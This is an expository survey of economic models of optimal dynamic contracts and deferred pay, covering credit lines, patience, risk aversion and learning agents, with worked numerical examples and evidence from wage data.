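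Every firm in the model eventually closes or outgrows its borrowing limit. In simulations, older firms are larger and grow more slowly and steadily. The risk of closure rises at first, since it takes several bad periods to use up the initial V, and then declines as firms age. Clementi and Hopenhayn cite evidence for most of these patterns, but point out that earlier models produce similar ones without hidden cash, for instance because owners gradually learn how productive their firms are. The patterns are therefore weak evidence that lenders hold rewards back.

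### When the borrower can run off with the loan

The lender may instead face a borrower who can default openly. *Optimal Lending Contracts and Firm Dynamics* (Albuquerque and Hopenhayn, 2004) extends Thomas and Worrall's model to firms whose good or bad fortunes persist and which the lender may close. The lender sees all revenue and commits to the contract, but the entrepreneur can walk away from it.

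In the simplest example, revenue is certain and the entrepreneur can steal the working capital, so the lender can safely advance no more than the value of his stake, V. Suppose the efficient amount of working capital is 100 and his stake starts at 50. If he takes no dividends, V grows at the rate of interest, about 11 per cent a year at δ = 0.9, and passes 100 in the seventh year. After that he can draw about 11 a year, the interest on his stake.

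The repayment schedule matters as much as the size of the loan. If the entrepreneur could choose how much to repay each year, he would keep the first year's revenue and leave, so the lender would have to start with a smaller loan.

Dividends come late in both models, but bad luck has different effects. Clementi and Hopenhayn also solve a version of their model in which the lender sees revenue and the entrepreneur can default. As in Thomas and Worrall's model, V then rises after a success and doesn't change after a failure, so the firm never shrinks or closes. Thomas and Worrall's company can invest efficiently once it owes the host 3.56, because it doesn't have to punish failures. The lender who can't see revenue has to wait until she owes the entrepreneur 16. In Albuquerque and Hopenhayn's full model, a firm can still shrink or close when its prospects worsen.

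### A promise that moves with every result

DeMarzo and Sannikov (2006), in *Optimal Security Design and Dynamic Capital Structure in a Continuous-Time Agency Model*, model a firm whose results arrive continuously. Its yearly earnings have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and it can lose any amount. The agent who runs the firm keeps a fraction λ of any cash he diverts. Investors discount at a yearly rate r, so their one-year discount factor δ is e⁻ʳ, and the agent discounts at a higher rate γ. If the investors close the firm, they receive L and he receives V_close, the value of his next-best option.

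Over a very short time dt, the promised value changes by

dV = γV dt − dI + λ(dY − μ dt),

where dI is what the investors pay him and dY is the cash he reports.

- γV dt is interest. A promise that the investors have not yet kept must grow at the agent's own discount rate to stay worth the same to him.
- dI comes off because a payment settles part of the promise.
- λ(dY − μ dt) is the reward or penalty for a surprise. If he hides one unit of cash, he gains λ and V falls by λ, so theft doesn't pay.

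The investors make V respond to results only as strongly as is needed to deter theft, because a stronger response would make V swing more widely and reach the closure point more often. DeMarzo and Sannikov show that the same contract is best if investors see the cash but not the agent's effort, provided they always want him to work.

The most the investors can expect, P(V), satisfies

rP(V) = μ + γV·P′(V) + ½λ²σ²·P″(V).

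The left side is the return the investors require. On the right, μ is the cash they expect, and the next term is the change in their position as interest adds to the promise. The last term is the effect of random swings in V, which is negative because a fall in V hurts the investors more than an equal rise helps them.

### The two boundaries

Three conditions complete the solution:

P(V_close) = L, P′(V_pay) = −1 and P″(V_pay) = 0.

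The first describes closure. An agent who still runs the firm can always steal a little, so the investors can give him as little as V_close only by closing the firm.

The second explains why the entrepreneur receives no cash while V is below V_pay. Like Thomas and Worrall's company, the investors reward him with promises while promises cost them less than cash. At V_pay the two cost the same, and the investors pay in cash any reward that would otherwise raise V above V_pay.

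The third condition makes V_pay the best possible payout boundary. Together with the differential equation, it gives

rP(V_pay) + γV_pay = μ.

At the boundary, the returns that the two sides require use up all the cash the firm expects to earn.

One of DeMarzo and Sannikov's examples has μ = 10, σ = 5, r = 10 per cent, γ = 15 per cent, L = 25 and λ = 1, with an agent who has no other option (V_close = 0). Solving the equation gives a payout boundary of about 26.4.

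| Promised value V | Investors' expected value P(V) | Total | Cost to investors of promising one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | −7.3 |
| 5 | 53.4 | 58.4 | −4.1 |
| 10 | 66.8 | 76.8 | −1.4 |
| 15 | 69.4 | 84.4 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 66.5 | 86.5 | 0.8 |
| 26.4 | 60.4 | 86.8 | 1.0 |

Near closure the cost is negative, because a slightly larger promise keeps the firm open longer, which makes even the investors better off. The total never reaches 100, which is what the firm would be worth if it ran forever and nobody could steal.

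The payout boundary is finite because the agent is less patient than the investors. The promise grows by 15 per cent a year, but the investors earn only 10 per cent on the money they hold back. Each unit they hold back costs them 0.05 a year but makes closure less likely. This benefit shrinks as V rises, and at V = 26.4 it no longer justifies the cost. If the agent discounted at 11 per cent, the investors would delay payouts until V reached about 35.

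If both sides had the same discount rate, the boundary condition would require the total to be the full 100. No V achieves this in a firm whose losses have no limit, because some danger of closure always remains. DeMarzo and Sannikov note that it would then be best to postpone the agent's consumption "forever". The two sides are also equally patient in Clementi and Hopenhayn's model, but there the firm can never lose more than the working capital, so a V of 16 removes the danger of closure and dividends can begin.

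### One firm's good and bad years

If the investors have all the bargaining power, they start the agent at about 14.2, where P(V) is highest. The next table shows one possible run of results, with each year treated as a single step and the figures rounded. The last column gives the firm's overdraft under an arrangement explained below.

| Year | Cash earned | Interest on V | Surprise | Paid to agent | V at year's end | Drawn on credit line |
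|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 2.1 | +4 | 0 | 20.3 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 15 | 3.0 | +5 | 2.0 | 26.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 26.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.0 | −8 | 0 | 22.4 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.4 | −9 | 0 | 16.7 | 9.7 |
| 6 | 1 | 2.5 | −9 | 0 | 10.2 | 16.2 |
| 7 | 2 | 1.5 | −8 | 0 | 3.8 | 22.6 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.6 | −6 | 0 | Firm closes | Limit reached |

The agent receives no money in the first good year and only 2 in the second. In year 3, he receives 4 for an ordinary result, because V is already at the boundary and the investors pay out the interest. The reserve he built up earlier then keeps the firm open through four very bad years. If the results of years 4 to 6 had come first, the firm would have closed in its third year.

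An agent with more bargaining power doesn't have to wait to be paid. Suppose the firm costs 30 to set up and investors compete until they just break even. They value their claim at 60.4 when V is at the payout boundary of 26.4, so they can start the agent there, pay for the set-up and give him 30.4 on the first day.

### A credit line, a debt and a share of the firm

DeMarzo and Sannikov show that ordinary financial claims can implement this contract. The agent holds a fraction λ of the shares, and the firm has long-term debt and a credit line, which is an overdraft with a fixed limit. In the example λ is 1, so he owns all the shares. The debt is 60.4, with interest of 6.04 a year, and the credit line has a limit of 26.4 and charges 15 per cent interest. The investors close the firm if it exceeds the limit or misses an interest payment on the debt.

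The entrepreneur's promised value always equals the unused part of the credit line. In year 3, for instance, the firm earned 10, paid about 6 on the debt and had nothing drawn on the line, so he could take the other 4 as a dividend. In year 4 the firm earned 2 and drew 4 on the line to make the debt payment.

The agent decides when to borrow and when to pay dividends, but he has no reason to depart from the plan. If he drew the whole credit line, paid himself a dividend and let the firm fail, he would get exactly V, which is what he expects from staying. Once he has repaid the line, he prefers dividends to leaving cash in the firm, where it would earn only 10 per cent.

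This balance depends on the investors judging the agent's patience correctly. If they design the contract for someone more patient, he draws the whole credit line and defaults on the first day. In a variant of the example where his discount rate lies between 10 and 11 per cent, DeMarzo and Sannikov calculate that underestimating it costs the investors about 90 per cent of their payoff. If they assume the highest rate instead, they lose at most about 2.5 per cent, so they should assume he is impatient and let him pay himself sooner.

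Riskier firms need a larger credit line, which delays dividends. If σ is 12.5 instead of 5, the limit rises to about 55 and the debt falls to 18. At a σ of about 19, the limit is 74 and the debt becomes negative, so the firm has to keep about 11 on deposit with its bank. DeMarzo and Sannikov offer this as a reason some firms hold cash at low interest while borrowing at high interest.

DeMarzo and Fishman (2007), in *Optimal Long-Term Financial Contracting*, derive the same three claims in a model with separate periods. Clementi and Hopenhayn show that if the lender also chooses how much working capital to advance, the interest payment on the debt has to vary with the firm's past results instead of being fixed.

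Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Security Design*, also start with separate periods and then make them ever shorter. Their contract converges to DeMarzo and Sannikov's, but they implement it with a cash reserve instead of a credit line. In the example, the firm would begin with 14.2 in the bank and pay dividends only once it had 26.4. If the reserve ran low, it would sell part of its assets and continue on a smaller scale. Using a reserve instead of a credit line doesn't change when the agent is paid. Biais and colleagues also explain that an entrepreneur as patient as the investors would wait to be paid until the firm was safe, while an impatient one is paid sooner and the firm never becomes safe.

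### A closure that neither side wants

When V reaches zero in the example, the investors collect 25. If they forgave part of the debt and restarted the agent at V = 14.2, they could expect 69.5, and he would be better off too. But if he expected them to do this, the threat of closure would be weaker, as with Thomas and Worrall's host.

DeMarzo and Sannikov solve for the best contract that the two sides would never want to rewrite. Under that contract, investors can break even only if the start-up cost is no more than the liquidation value L. The firm in the example costs 30 to set up and would fetch 25 in liquidation, so it would get no funding, even though investors able to commit to the original terms could expect to get back more than twice their outlay.

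Clementi and Hopenhayn reach a similar conclusion about collateral. If the firm's assets would sell for a high enough price, closing the firm costs little, so the lender will carry out the threat without any special commitment, and she never lends more than that price. If the assets would sell for little, she can lend more than they are worth, but only if she can commit to a closure that both sides will regret. Long contracts are therefore most valuable for projects whose costs are mostly sunk.

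### Cash that leaks out early

Lenders in some countries have little control over a firm's cash. *Why Doesn't Technology Flow from Rich to Poor Countries?* (Cole, Greenwood and Sanchez, 2015) examines how this limits backloading. In its model, a new venture tries to climb a ladder of productivity levels, and only the entrepreneur knows which level it has reached. The lender audits every report that the venture has failed to move up. The entrepreneur can always keep part of the cash flow, because the courts are too weak to secure it for the lender. Beyond that, she rewards him only if the venture reaches the top.

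A simple example shows the cost of such leakage. Suppose a venture has an even chance of reaching the top, and the entrepreneur will admit that it has done so only if this leaves him 60 better off than claiming failure. A lender who controls all the cash pays him 60 at the top and nothing otherwise, or 30 on average. If 20 leaks to him whatever he reports, he must end up with 80 at the top and gets 20 otherwise, or 50 on average. The leak adds its full 20 to the lender's cost because money he gets in any case can't reward him for telling the truth. If the venture is expected to return 45 more than its other costs, she would finance it without the leak but not with it.

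Weak finance most affects technologies whose profits arrive late. Cole and colleagues compare three technologies. The most advanced needs a large investment and earns most of its profit near the end of a venture's life. The simplest costs less to start and pays off quickly, so a firm can soon finance itself from its earnings. When wages and other costs are matched to each country, firms in the model adopt the advanced technology in the United States, the intermediate one in Mexico and the simplest in India. Cheap labour in India and Mexico doesn't make up for weaker finance. Even American lenders could not fund the advanced technology with a series of short contracts, because these would not let them hold rewards back for long enough.

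Cole and colleagues describe this as an illustration, not a formal test. In the model, differences in finance explain a significant part of the income gaps between the three countries, but not most of them.

### A deadline, and a firm with nothing to hide

In the models so far, the timing of the agent's pay depends on results. *A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon* has a single final payment on a fixed date, so only the amount depends on results. The incentive is stronger late in the contract, when a given result raises or lowers the final payment by more.

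The principal guards against early bad luck by starting the agent on a higher promise and making his pay less sensitive to results at first. She can safely raise the sensitivity as the deadline approaches, because less time remains for a ruinous run of results. At the deadline it reaches the level that would be best if he could bear unlimited losses. Economists often attribute stronger incentives near the end of an executive's contract to a fading concern for reputation, but this model produces the same pattern without that concern. In DeMarzo and Sannikov's model, by contrast, the sensitivity is always λ, because stealing is equally tempting at any time.

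Dividends can also come late when nobody is hiding anything. *A Theory of Cash Flow-Based Financing with Distress Resolution* (Hartman-Glaser, Mayer and Milbradt, 2024) describes a firm whose cash flow everyone sees and where no manager can steal or shirk. But the owners have no more money to put in, and new shareholders appear only at random times. Until they do, the firm relies on its own cash and on a lender who charges for bearing risk.

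The best contract again has two boundaries, this time for the firm's net liquidity, a measure of its cash minus what it owes. The owners take dividends only at the upper boundary, where they stop saving because cash inside the firm earns less than the market rate, much as the agent's impatience limits saving in DeMarzo and Sannikov's model. At the lower boundary, the owners lose the firm. The lender then either sells the firm's assets or, if she values its future earnings more highly, keeps it running until new shareholders arrive.

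Hartman-Glaser and colleagues derive the same late dividends from just a shortage of cash. If a young firm pays no dividends for years, an outsider can't tell from that alone whether its investors are holding back a reward or its owners are saving for a bad year.

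## When early or even payment does better

In DeMarzo and Sannikov's model, investors start paying dividends while the firm can still fail, because the agent is less patient than they are. A preference for steady consumption, private savings and a tight budget can also make late rewards a poor choice, and some agents do not respond to promised rewards at all.

### What a promise to an impatient agent costs

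Let δ_P be the principal's discount factor and δ_A the agent's. If she promises him x next year, the promise costs her δ_P·x today, but he will give up no more than δ_A·x for it. She therefore loses

(δ_P − δ_A)x.

With δ_P = 0.9 and δ_A = 0.81, for example, a promise of 100 costs her 90 and is worth 81 to him.

The principal may still want to delay payment if it becomes clearer over time how well the agent has worked. Suppose a loan officer can check an application at a personal cost of 10. A checked loan never defaults, while an unchecked one has an even chance of defaulting each year. The bank pays him a bonus if the loan is still sound after t years. An unchecked loan survives that long with probability ½ᵗ, so to make him check, the bonus must be worth at least 10/(1 − ½ᵗ) to him today.

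| Bonus paid after | Present cost to the bank if both discount at 0.9 | Present cost if the officer discounts at 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| 2 years | 13.3 | 16.5 |
| 3 years | 11.4 | 15.7 |
| 4 years | 10.7 | 16.3 |
| 5 years | 10.3 | 17.5 |

The bank gains from every extra year of waiting if it and the officer discount the future equally, but if the officer is more impatient, it should pay after three years, when another year's evidence is no longer worth the delay. *Only Time Will Tell*, by Inderst and Opp, characterises the best contracts for actions whose effects show up over time. If the agent is risk-neutral but impatient, the best contract pays only for the best possible record, on at most two dates.

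Krasikov and colleagues study how impatience changes a contract with no end date. In their model, a supplier provides a firm with capital. The firm's productivity, which only the firm knows, is high or low and tends to persist. The firm can pay in advance, so limited liability does not constrain the contract. The firm may leave whenever its promised value would fall below zero.

Suppose capital of k yields 6√k when productivity is high and 4√k when it is low, so the efficient amounts are 9 and 4. Productivity stays the same from one year to the next with probability 0.7. A productive firm that claims low productivity gains 2√k, so the supplier must leave it at least that much rent for telling the truth. She can reduce this rent by giving less capital to firms that report low productivity.

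If the principal and the firm both have a discount factor of 0.9, the principal stops keeping the firm's rents small after the first high report. From then on, she can charge the firm in advance for the full value of its future rents, so they cost her nothing. If the firm's discount factor is 0.81, a rent of 100 paid next period costs her 90 today, but she can charge the firm only 81 for it, so she keeps the rents small forever.

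| Low reports in a row | Capital before any high report | Capital after a high report | The same, if both discount at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.08 | 3.38 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.79 | 3.51 | 4 |
| Very many | 3.65 | 3.65 | 4 |

Each high report brings the firm the efficient 9 and wipes out its earlier record. The next low report starts the climb from 3.12 again. The supplier cuts capital most at that point because the firm has just been productive and was likely to be so again, which made the rent likely to fall due. In general, she treats the first low report after a high one as if productivity were lower than it is, by an amount proportional to

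(1 − δ_A/δ_P) × α/(1 − α),

where α is the chance that high productivity lasts another year. The expression is zero only if the two sides are equally patient. A more patient supplier doesn't solve the problem, because the contract approaches efficiency only if the firm becomes very patient too. No run of good reports can make the firm a vested partner like Krishna and Taylor's shop manager.

*Impatience versus Incentives* (Opp and Zhu, 2015) shows that terms can also cycle when nothing is hidden or uncertain, if the agent is impatient. It starts from the kind of self-enforcing agreement that Ray studied. With the discount factors used here, the agent would give up as much as 1.23 next year for 1 today, and the principal would give up 1 today for anything above 1.11 next year. Both therefore gain if he takes his share of the surplus early and she takes hers late. But Ray's theorem supports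 paying the agent later, because an agent who has already received his share has little reason to keep to the agreement.

An earlier version of *Impatience vs. incentives* (Zhu and Opp, 2014) shows that contract terms settle down when either the agent's impatience or the need for incentives dominates, but that efficient contracts alternate between favouring the agent and favouring the principal when the two conflict strongly. The prospect of good terms soon can motivate even an impatient agent, and the principal collects her share each time those terms end. Ray's result is a limiting case of this one.

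Levin's finding that the same terms in every period are often best also depends on equal patience. Chou, Itoh and Chen (2018), in *Relational Incentive Contracts with Hidden Action and Unequal Discounting*, show that when the principal and agent are not equally patient, the best terms may have to change over time, even if the agent can pay fines.

### Why a risk-averse agent should spend early

A risk-averse agent loses from deferral even if he is as patient as the principal, because uneven pay means uneven consumption. In 1985 William Rogerson derived a condition that the best contract for such an agent must meet. *Notes on Inverse Euler equation and Savings Distortions* presents his two-period model. The agent works unobserved in the first period, and an uncertain result follows in the second. He consumes his pay in each period.

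If u′(c) is again the satisfaction from one more unit of pay, one more unit of satisfaction costs the principal 1/u′(c). Suppose she gives him slightly more satisfaction in the first period and takes the same amount away, with interest, after every possible result in the second. His total satisfaction stays the same. So does the gap between succeeding and failing, and he works as hard as before. The contract is therefore as cheap as possible only if satisfaction costs her the same at both dates:

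1/u′(c₀) = E[1/u′(c₁)].

This does not settle whether pay rises or falls. Suppose that motivating the agent takes second-period pay of 15 after a success and 5 after a failure, each equally likely, or 10 on average. The right first-period pay depends on how much he dislikes risk:

- 9.33, if his satisfaction grows with the square root of pay
- 10, if it grows with the logarithm of pay, which means a stronger dislike of risk
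- 11.18, if it falls with 1/pay, which means a stronger dislike still.

Pay is backloaded in the first case, even in the second and frontloaded in the third.

In all three, the agent would like to save. With logarithmic satisfaction, one more unit is worth 1/10 = 0.10 to him in the first period and, on average, ½(1/15 + 1/5) = 0.13 in the second. If he saved 1, he would have 16 after a success and 6 after a failure. The gap in satisfaction between the two would shrink by about a tenth, so if the contract gave him only just enough reason to work, he would shirk. The principal therefore wants him to consume more and save less in the first period than he would choose.

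### When pay comes late all the same

Rogerson's argument assumes that the principal can lower pay at either date, which she can't do once pay has reached zero. *A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Sannikov 2007, in print 2008) shows what happens then. In its model, pay can't be negative, both sides are equally patient, and the principal commits to the contract. The agent is risk-averse and can't save or borrow. The principal can't observe his effort, and the project's output fluctuates continuously.

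The principal in Sannikov's model can reward the agent with cash now or with a promise of more later. An extra unit of utility costs her 1/u′(c) in cash or −P′(V) as a promise, where V is the utility she has promised the agent. While promises are cheaper, she pays the agent nothing, like the company in Thomas and Worrall's model. Sannikov calls this range of V probationary. Zero pay makes V rise as fast as possible, away from the point where the relationship fails. Above this range the two costs are equal, pay rises with V, and Rogerson's condition holds from one moment to the next.

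The agent stops working permanently if V falls to zero or rises high enough. At zero, all pay has to stop, since an agent with pay still to come could sit idle and collect it. When V is high enough, the principal retires him on a steady income, because he is so well off that more money hardly pleases him and paying him to work costs more than it brings in.

How late the pay comes depends partly on the options open to each side. A better outside option for the agent makes wages more backloaded, because low pay at the start moves V away from the level at which the agent would quit. The chance of promotion also makes wages more backloaded, because the agent will accept less now in return for a prospect that costs the principal little. If the agent is very patient, V has no tendency to rise or fall.

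Sannikov also distinguishes late pay from late incentives. An agent who expects his wage to rise whatever he does has no reason to work. In Sannikov's model, a better outside option makes wages rise more steeply, but it also makes the best contract rely more on immediate rewards, because distant rewards motivate an agent less when he may leave. When the principal can promote or replace the agent, the contract relies more on distant rewards, the agent works harder, and the principal earns more.

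### Savings the employer can and cannot see

Sannikov leaves out secret saving because it would make the problem much harder. Dilmé and Garrett (2023), in *Relational Contracts*, can include it because the employer in their model sees how hard the worker works. The worker is risk-averse, starts with some savings, and can save or borrow at the same interest rate as the employer.

Suppose a worker has savings of 100 and δ = 0.9, so he could consume 10 a year forever without working. His satisfaction grows with the logarithm of his consumption, and a year of work is as unpleasant to him as halving his consumption for that year. He will therefore work every year only if he can then consume 20 a year. If the employer can commit to her side of the contract, she achieves the first best. The table shows the earliest payments that keep him at work.

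| Year | Pay if his savings are private | Pay if she can see them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 10 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 10 |
| 10 | 10.7 | 10 |
| 20 | 12.7 | 10 |
| Eventually | 13.9 | 10 |

Both columns have a present value of 100, and the agent consumes 20 a year under either. But if the principal paid 10 a year without seeing his savings, he would do better to work for one year, save most of the money and quit. He could then consume 11 a year for life, which is worth more to him than the year's leisure he gave up. A first payment of 7.2 is just low enough that he no longer gains by doing this. Later payments have to be larger because each year of work can leave him richer, and a richer man needs more money to put up with the same effort.

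If the employer can see what the worker consumes, she can require him to consume 20 in the first year, which uses up his pay and the income from his savings. He then starts the second year with 100 again, so quitting is no more attractive than before, and pay can be the same every year. In this example, the employer has to backload because the worker's savings are secret, not because of a lack of money.

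If neither the employer nor the worker can commit, rising payments are harder to sustain because the employer must still want to make the largest one. In one example, the worker produces 27.7 a year, his discomfort grows with the square of his output, and his savings always give him 10 a year. The discount factor δ must then be at least 0.50 if the employer can't see his savings, but only 0.36 if she can.

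Below those levels the two cases move in opposite directions. With private savings, effort may hold steady at first but eventually declines, and pay falls while the worker's savings grow. He becomes more expensive to motivate, so the employer expects less profit and can credibly promise only smaller payments, which motivate less effort.

When the employer can see the worker's savings, the agreement has the worker consume enough in the early years to run down his wealth. As he gets poorer, he will do more for the same money, so effort, pay and the employer's profit all rise, and the relationship approaches efficiency. Unlike Ray's agreements, this one shifts in the employer's favour over time, because the worker depends more on the job as his wealth falls. Dilmé and Garrett cite legal scholars who argue that social norms against saving have this effect on real employees.

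### Paying the same for every result

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (1987), the best contract pays the same amount for a given result whenever it occurs. The principal keeps a running total for each kind of event, such as a large sale or a complaint, and pays a fixed rate on each total. The order of events does not affect pay, whereas in Krishna and Taylor's model it can determine whether a manager becomes a partner.

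Edmans and Gabaix, in *A Primer on Tractable Incentive Contracts*, list four assumptions behind the result:

- The agent's utility is exponential, so his dislike of a given risk doesn't change as he gets richer or poorer.
- His effort costs him something equivalent to money.
- The noise in his results is normally distributed.
- Time is continuous, so he can adjust his effort at every moment.

Under the first two assumptions, neither past luck nor past pay affects how the agent weighs effort against money, so he faces the same problem every day and the principal gains nothing by varying the terms. Under the fourth, varying them is also dangerous, because an agent who watches his results as they come in can exploit any nonlinearity in pay. An annual target, for instance, encourages him to slacken in the way Jerath and Long describe.

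The problem then reduces to choosing one rate. Suppose a trader's effort e adds e to his expected profit for the year and costs him e²/2, and his actual profit varies around the expected one with a variance of 1. If he keeps a share β of the profit, he chooses e = β. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, bearing the risk costs him β²/2. The surplus is

β − β²/2 − β²/2,

which is largest at β = ½. His half of the expected profit, 0.25, exactly covers his effort and his risk, so he needs no salary. Half of whatever he makes is his, from the first day to the last.

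The trader must also bear half of any loss, and he makes a loss in about 31 per cent of years. Limited liability rules this out. His tastes and the noise are unchanged, but the linear contract also needs pay that can fall without limit. Once pay has a floor, past results matter again, because a trader deep in loss has nothing left to forfeit, while one who is well ahead does. The best contract will treat the two differently, as Ohlendorf and Schmitz found for agents who have succeeded and agents who have failed.

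Sannikov's model puts a floor on pay and lets the agent's tastes change as he gets richer, yet its contract is still close to linear over short periods. Linear pay may therefore be a good guide to a month's commission for someone in a secure position, but a poor one to pay over a career.

### A principal with a fixed budget

The principals so far could always afford the reward they wanted to defer. In *The Design of Optimal Dependency and Rewards* (Solan, Tabbach and Zhao, 2025), the principal has a fixed budget B, as a research agency might have for a grant with a midterm review. The agent can perform a task in each of two periods. At the start of each period, he privately learns his cost of performing it, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Rewards can't be negative. The principal wants as many performances as possible and places no value on unspent money.

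She sets three rewards: one for performing in the first period, one for performing only in the second, and one for performing a second time. The next table gives the expected number of performances under some simple schemes.

| Budget B | All of B for the first performance, whenever it comes | Half of B for each performance | All of B, but only after two performances | Best possible scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
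| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| 1.45 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.90 | 1.90 |

With a budget of 0.5, the principal should reward only the first performance. If she held everything back for a second one, the agent would have to cover both costs out of 0.5. He would start only if his first cost were below 0.125, and even then he would give up half the time. If she rewards the first performance instead, an agent with a high cost in the first period can still earn the whole budget in the second. Once he has performed, he has no reason to do so again, but he would rarely have had two low costs anyway.

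With a reward of 1.45, withholding payment until the second performance has its usual advantage. An agent who has performed once will always perform again, because his cost is always below the reward. He expects the second performance to cost him 0.5, so he starts whenever his first cost is below 0.95. If the principal instead paid the full 1.45 for one performance, every agent would perform exactly once.

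The switch comes at a budget of 1. The best scheme rewards only the first performance when the budget is below about 0.6, only the second when it is above about 1.4, and a mix of the two in between. At a budget of 1, for example, the principal can pay 2/3 for a performance in the first period, another 1/3 for a repeat, and 1 to anyone who performs only in the second. With a budget above 1, she can pay some of it after the first performance without losing anything, as long as 1 is left for the second.

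Liu's principal values money, so she gains from any reward she doesn't have to pay, and she can always offer a smaller one. The principal with a fixed budget gains nothing by saving money. She has to decide whether her budget is enough to pay the same agent for two performances.

The result also depends on the two costs being independent. If the principal has a budget of 1 and pays it only after two performances, half of all agents perform twice when their second cost always equals their first, and all of them do when a low first cost always means a high second one and the two add up to 1. Solan and colleagues find that if the principal could choose agents with any pattern of costs, paying only for the second performance would be among the best schemes at every budget. They regard this finding as mainly theoretical because the pattern it requires is so special.

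### An agent who looks only backwards

Every argument for backloading assumes that the agent thinks about what he still stands to gain. *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, by Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, instead studies an agent who uses a learning algorithm. In each round he adds up what each available action would have earned him so far and almost always picks the one with the highest total. Such an agent has "no regret" in the technical sense that, over a long run, he does about as well as he would have by sticking to any single action.

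In their example, the agent can idle at no cost and never succeed, make a moderate effort at a cost of 1/6 and succeed half the time, or make a full effort at a cost of 1/2 and always succeed. A success is worth 1 to the principal, who pays him a share of it. If that share must be the same in every round, she can earn at most 1/3 a round, or 400 over 1,200 rounds.

Suppose instead that the principal pays a share just above 2/3 for the first 600 rounds and nothing after that. At exactly 2/3, moderate and full effort would each earn the agent 1/6 a round. The slightly higher share makes full effort the better choice, and the principal earns 1/3 a round, as before. When she stops paying, moderate and full effort each have a running total of about 100, against 0 for idling. Full effort now loses 1/2 a round, so its total immediately drops below that of moderate effort, which loses only 1/6 a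 round and stays above zero for another 600 rounds. The agent therefore switches to moderate effort and continues, unpaid, until the end. The principal earns 200 in the first half and 300 in the second, and the agent ends up with roughly nothing.

Reversing the order would leave the principal with no effort from the agent. If she paid nothing for the first 600 rounds and a share of 2/3 for the next 600, the cumulative payoff from effort would fall to −100 for moderate effort and −300 for full effort by the end of the first half, so the agent would idle throughout it. In the second half, moderate effort would gain 1/6 a round and its total would return to zero only in the last round, so he would idle through that half as well.

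The case for deferring pay reverses when the agent learns from past payments instead of looking ahead. A promised reward doesn't motivate him until he has seen it paid, but he keeps working after payments stop because he was paid before. A forward-looking agent would stop working as soon as his share dropped to zero.

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that a principal who can only pay a share of the outcome does best by paying a fixed share for a time and then nothing. With more elaborate payments, she can sometimes do better. In some cases, the generous early phase leads the agent to much more productive work than any constant contract would, and both sides are better off.

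The scheme would not work on an agent with a slightly more demanding learning algorithm. In the example, the agent has no regret about failing to repeat a single action throughout, since 1,200 rounds of moderate effort or of idling would also have earned him about nothing. But he would have been 100 better off idling in exactly the rounds when he made a moderate effort. Against an agent whose algorithm rules out this second kind of regret, the principal can do no better than the best constant contract. She also needs to know when the relationship will end, because the unpaid phase has to stop before the agent's good experiences run out. The less certain she is of the final date, the smaller the gain she can guarantee herself over a constant share.

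## What wage data, experiments and pay rules show

An agent who learned only from past payments would ignore a pension he had never received. Whether real workers respond to future pay is an empirical question. Most tests involve employees, whose pay usually rises with their years in a job.

Deferred pay is only one possible reason for this rise. Workers may be learning skills that are useful anywhere or only in their present firm. Sorting may also play a part, because people whose jobs suit them badly tend to leave, so those who have stayed for ten years earn more on average even if nobody's own pay has grown. Or the employer may be insuring workers, as in Harris and Holmström's model. To separate these explanations, economists need to know what workers produce or how closely employers watch them.

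| Why pay rises with years in the job | Pay compared with output | Effect of closer supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Workers learn skills useful anywhere | About equal throughout, after the cost of training | None |
| Workers learn skills useful only in this firm | Higher at first, lower later | None |
| Workers leave jobs that suit them badly | About equal throughout | None |
| The employer insures workers | Lower at first, higher later on average | None |
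| The employer defers pay to deter shirking | Lower at first, higher later | Pay rises less steeply |

### Inferring output from the pay of new recruits

Few firms record what each worker produces. Kotlikoff and Gokhale (1991), in *Estimating a Firm's Age-Productivity Profile Using the Present Value of Workers' Earnings*, infer it from pay. They assume that an employer expects each recruit's total pay over his time in the firm to equal the value of what he produces.

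Suppose a firm pays 80 to a recruit who will work for one period, when he is old. A recruit who will work both when young and when old gets 70 and then 110, or 180 in total. If all old workers produce the same amount, an old worker produces 80 and a young one produces the remaining 100. The worker who stays for both periods therefore earns 30 less than he produces when young and 30 more when old.

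Kotlikoff and Gokhale applied this reasoning to the earnings of more than 300,000 employees of a large American company, mainly a sales business, between 1969 and 1983. They added the pension rights each worker built up and allowed for the chance of leaving. In all five groups they studied, workers produced more than they earned when young and less when older, although after 61 salesmen again produced more than they earned. A woman hired for office work at 35 earned $22,616 a year and produced an estimated $33,604. At 57 she earned $42,526 and produced an estimated $28,117.

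The gap was widest among male managers, who produced more than twice their pay at 35 and earned more than twice their output by 57. Sales staff earned close to what they produced at almost every age. The firm paid them largely by commission, so it had less reason to defer their pay.

By 1980, the company owed its existing workers more than they would go on to produce. The difference was 1.16 times their annual pay, and for male managers it was 4.88 times. Akerlof and Katz would call this the workers' trust fund. In their example, a fund of one year's pay deters a worker who could gain a fifth of his pay by shirking, if the employer catches shirkers at a rate of 0.2 a year. A fund of nearly five years' pay makes sense as a deterrent only if managers are much harder to catch or have much more to gain.

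The estimates may also be too large. They imply that male managers have negative output after 62, though Kotlikoff and Gokhale suggest this may only reflect a curve that fits badly at the oldest ages. A more serious problem is that the method assumes a newcomer aged 55 is as productive as a 55-year-old who has been at the firm for thirty years. If experience in the firm makes people more productive, part of the veteran's apparent overpayment is a reward for skill. Kotlikoff and Gokhale could not estimate the two effects separately, though they found curves of broadly similar shape for people hired before and after 35.

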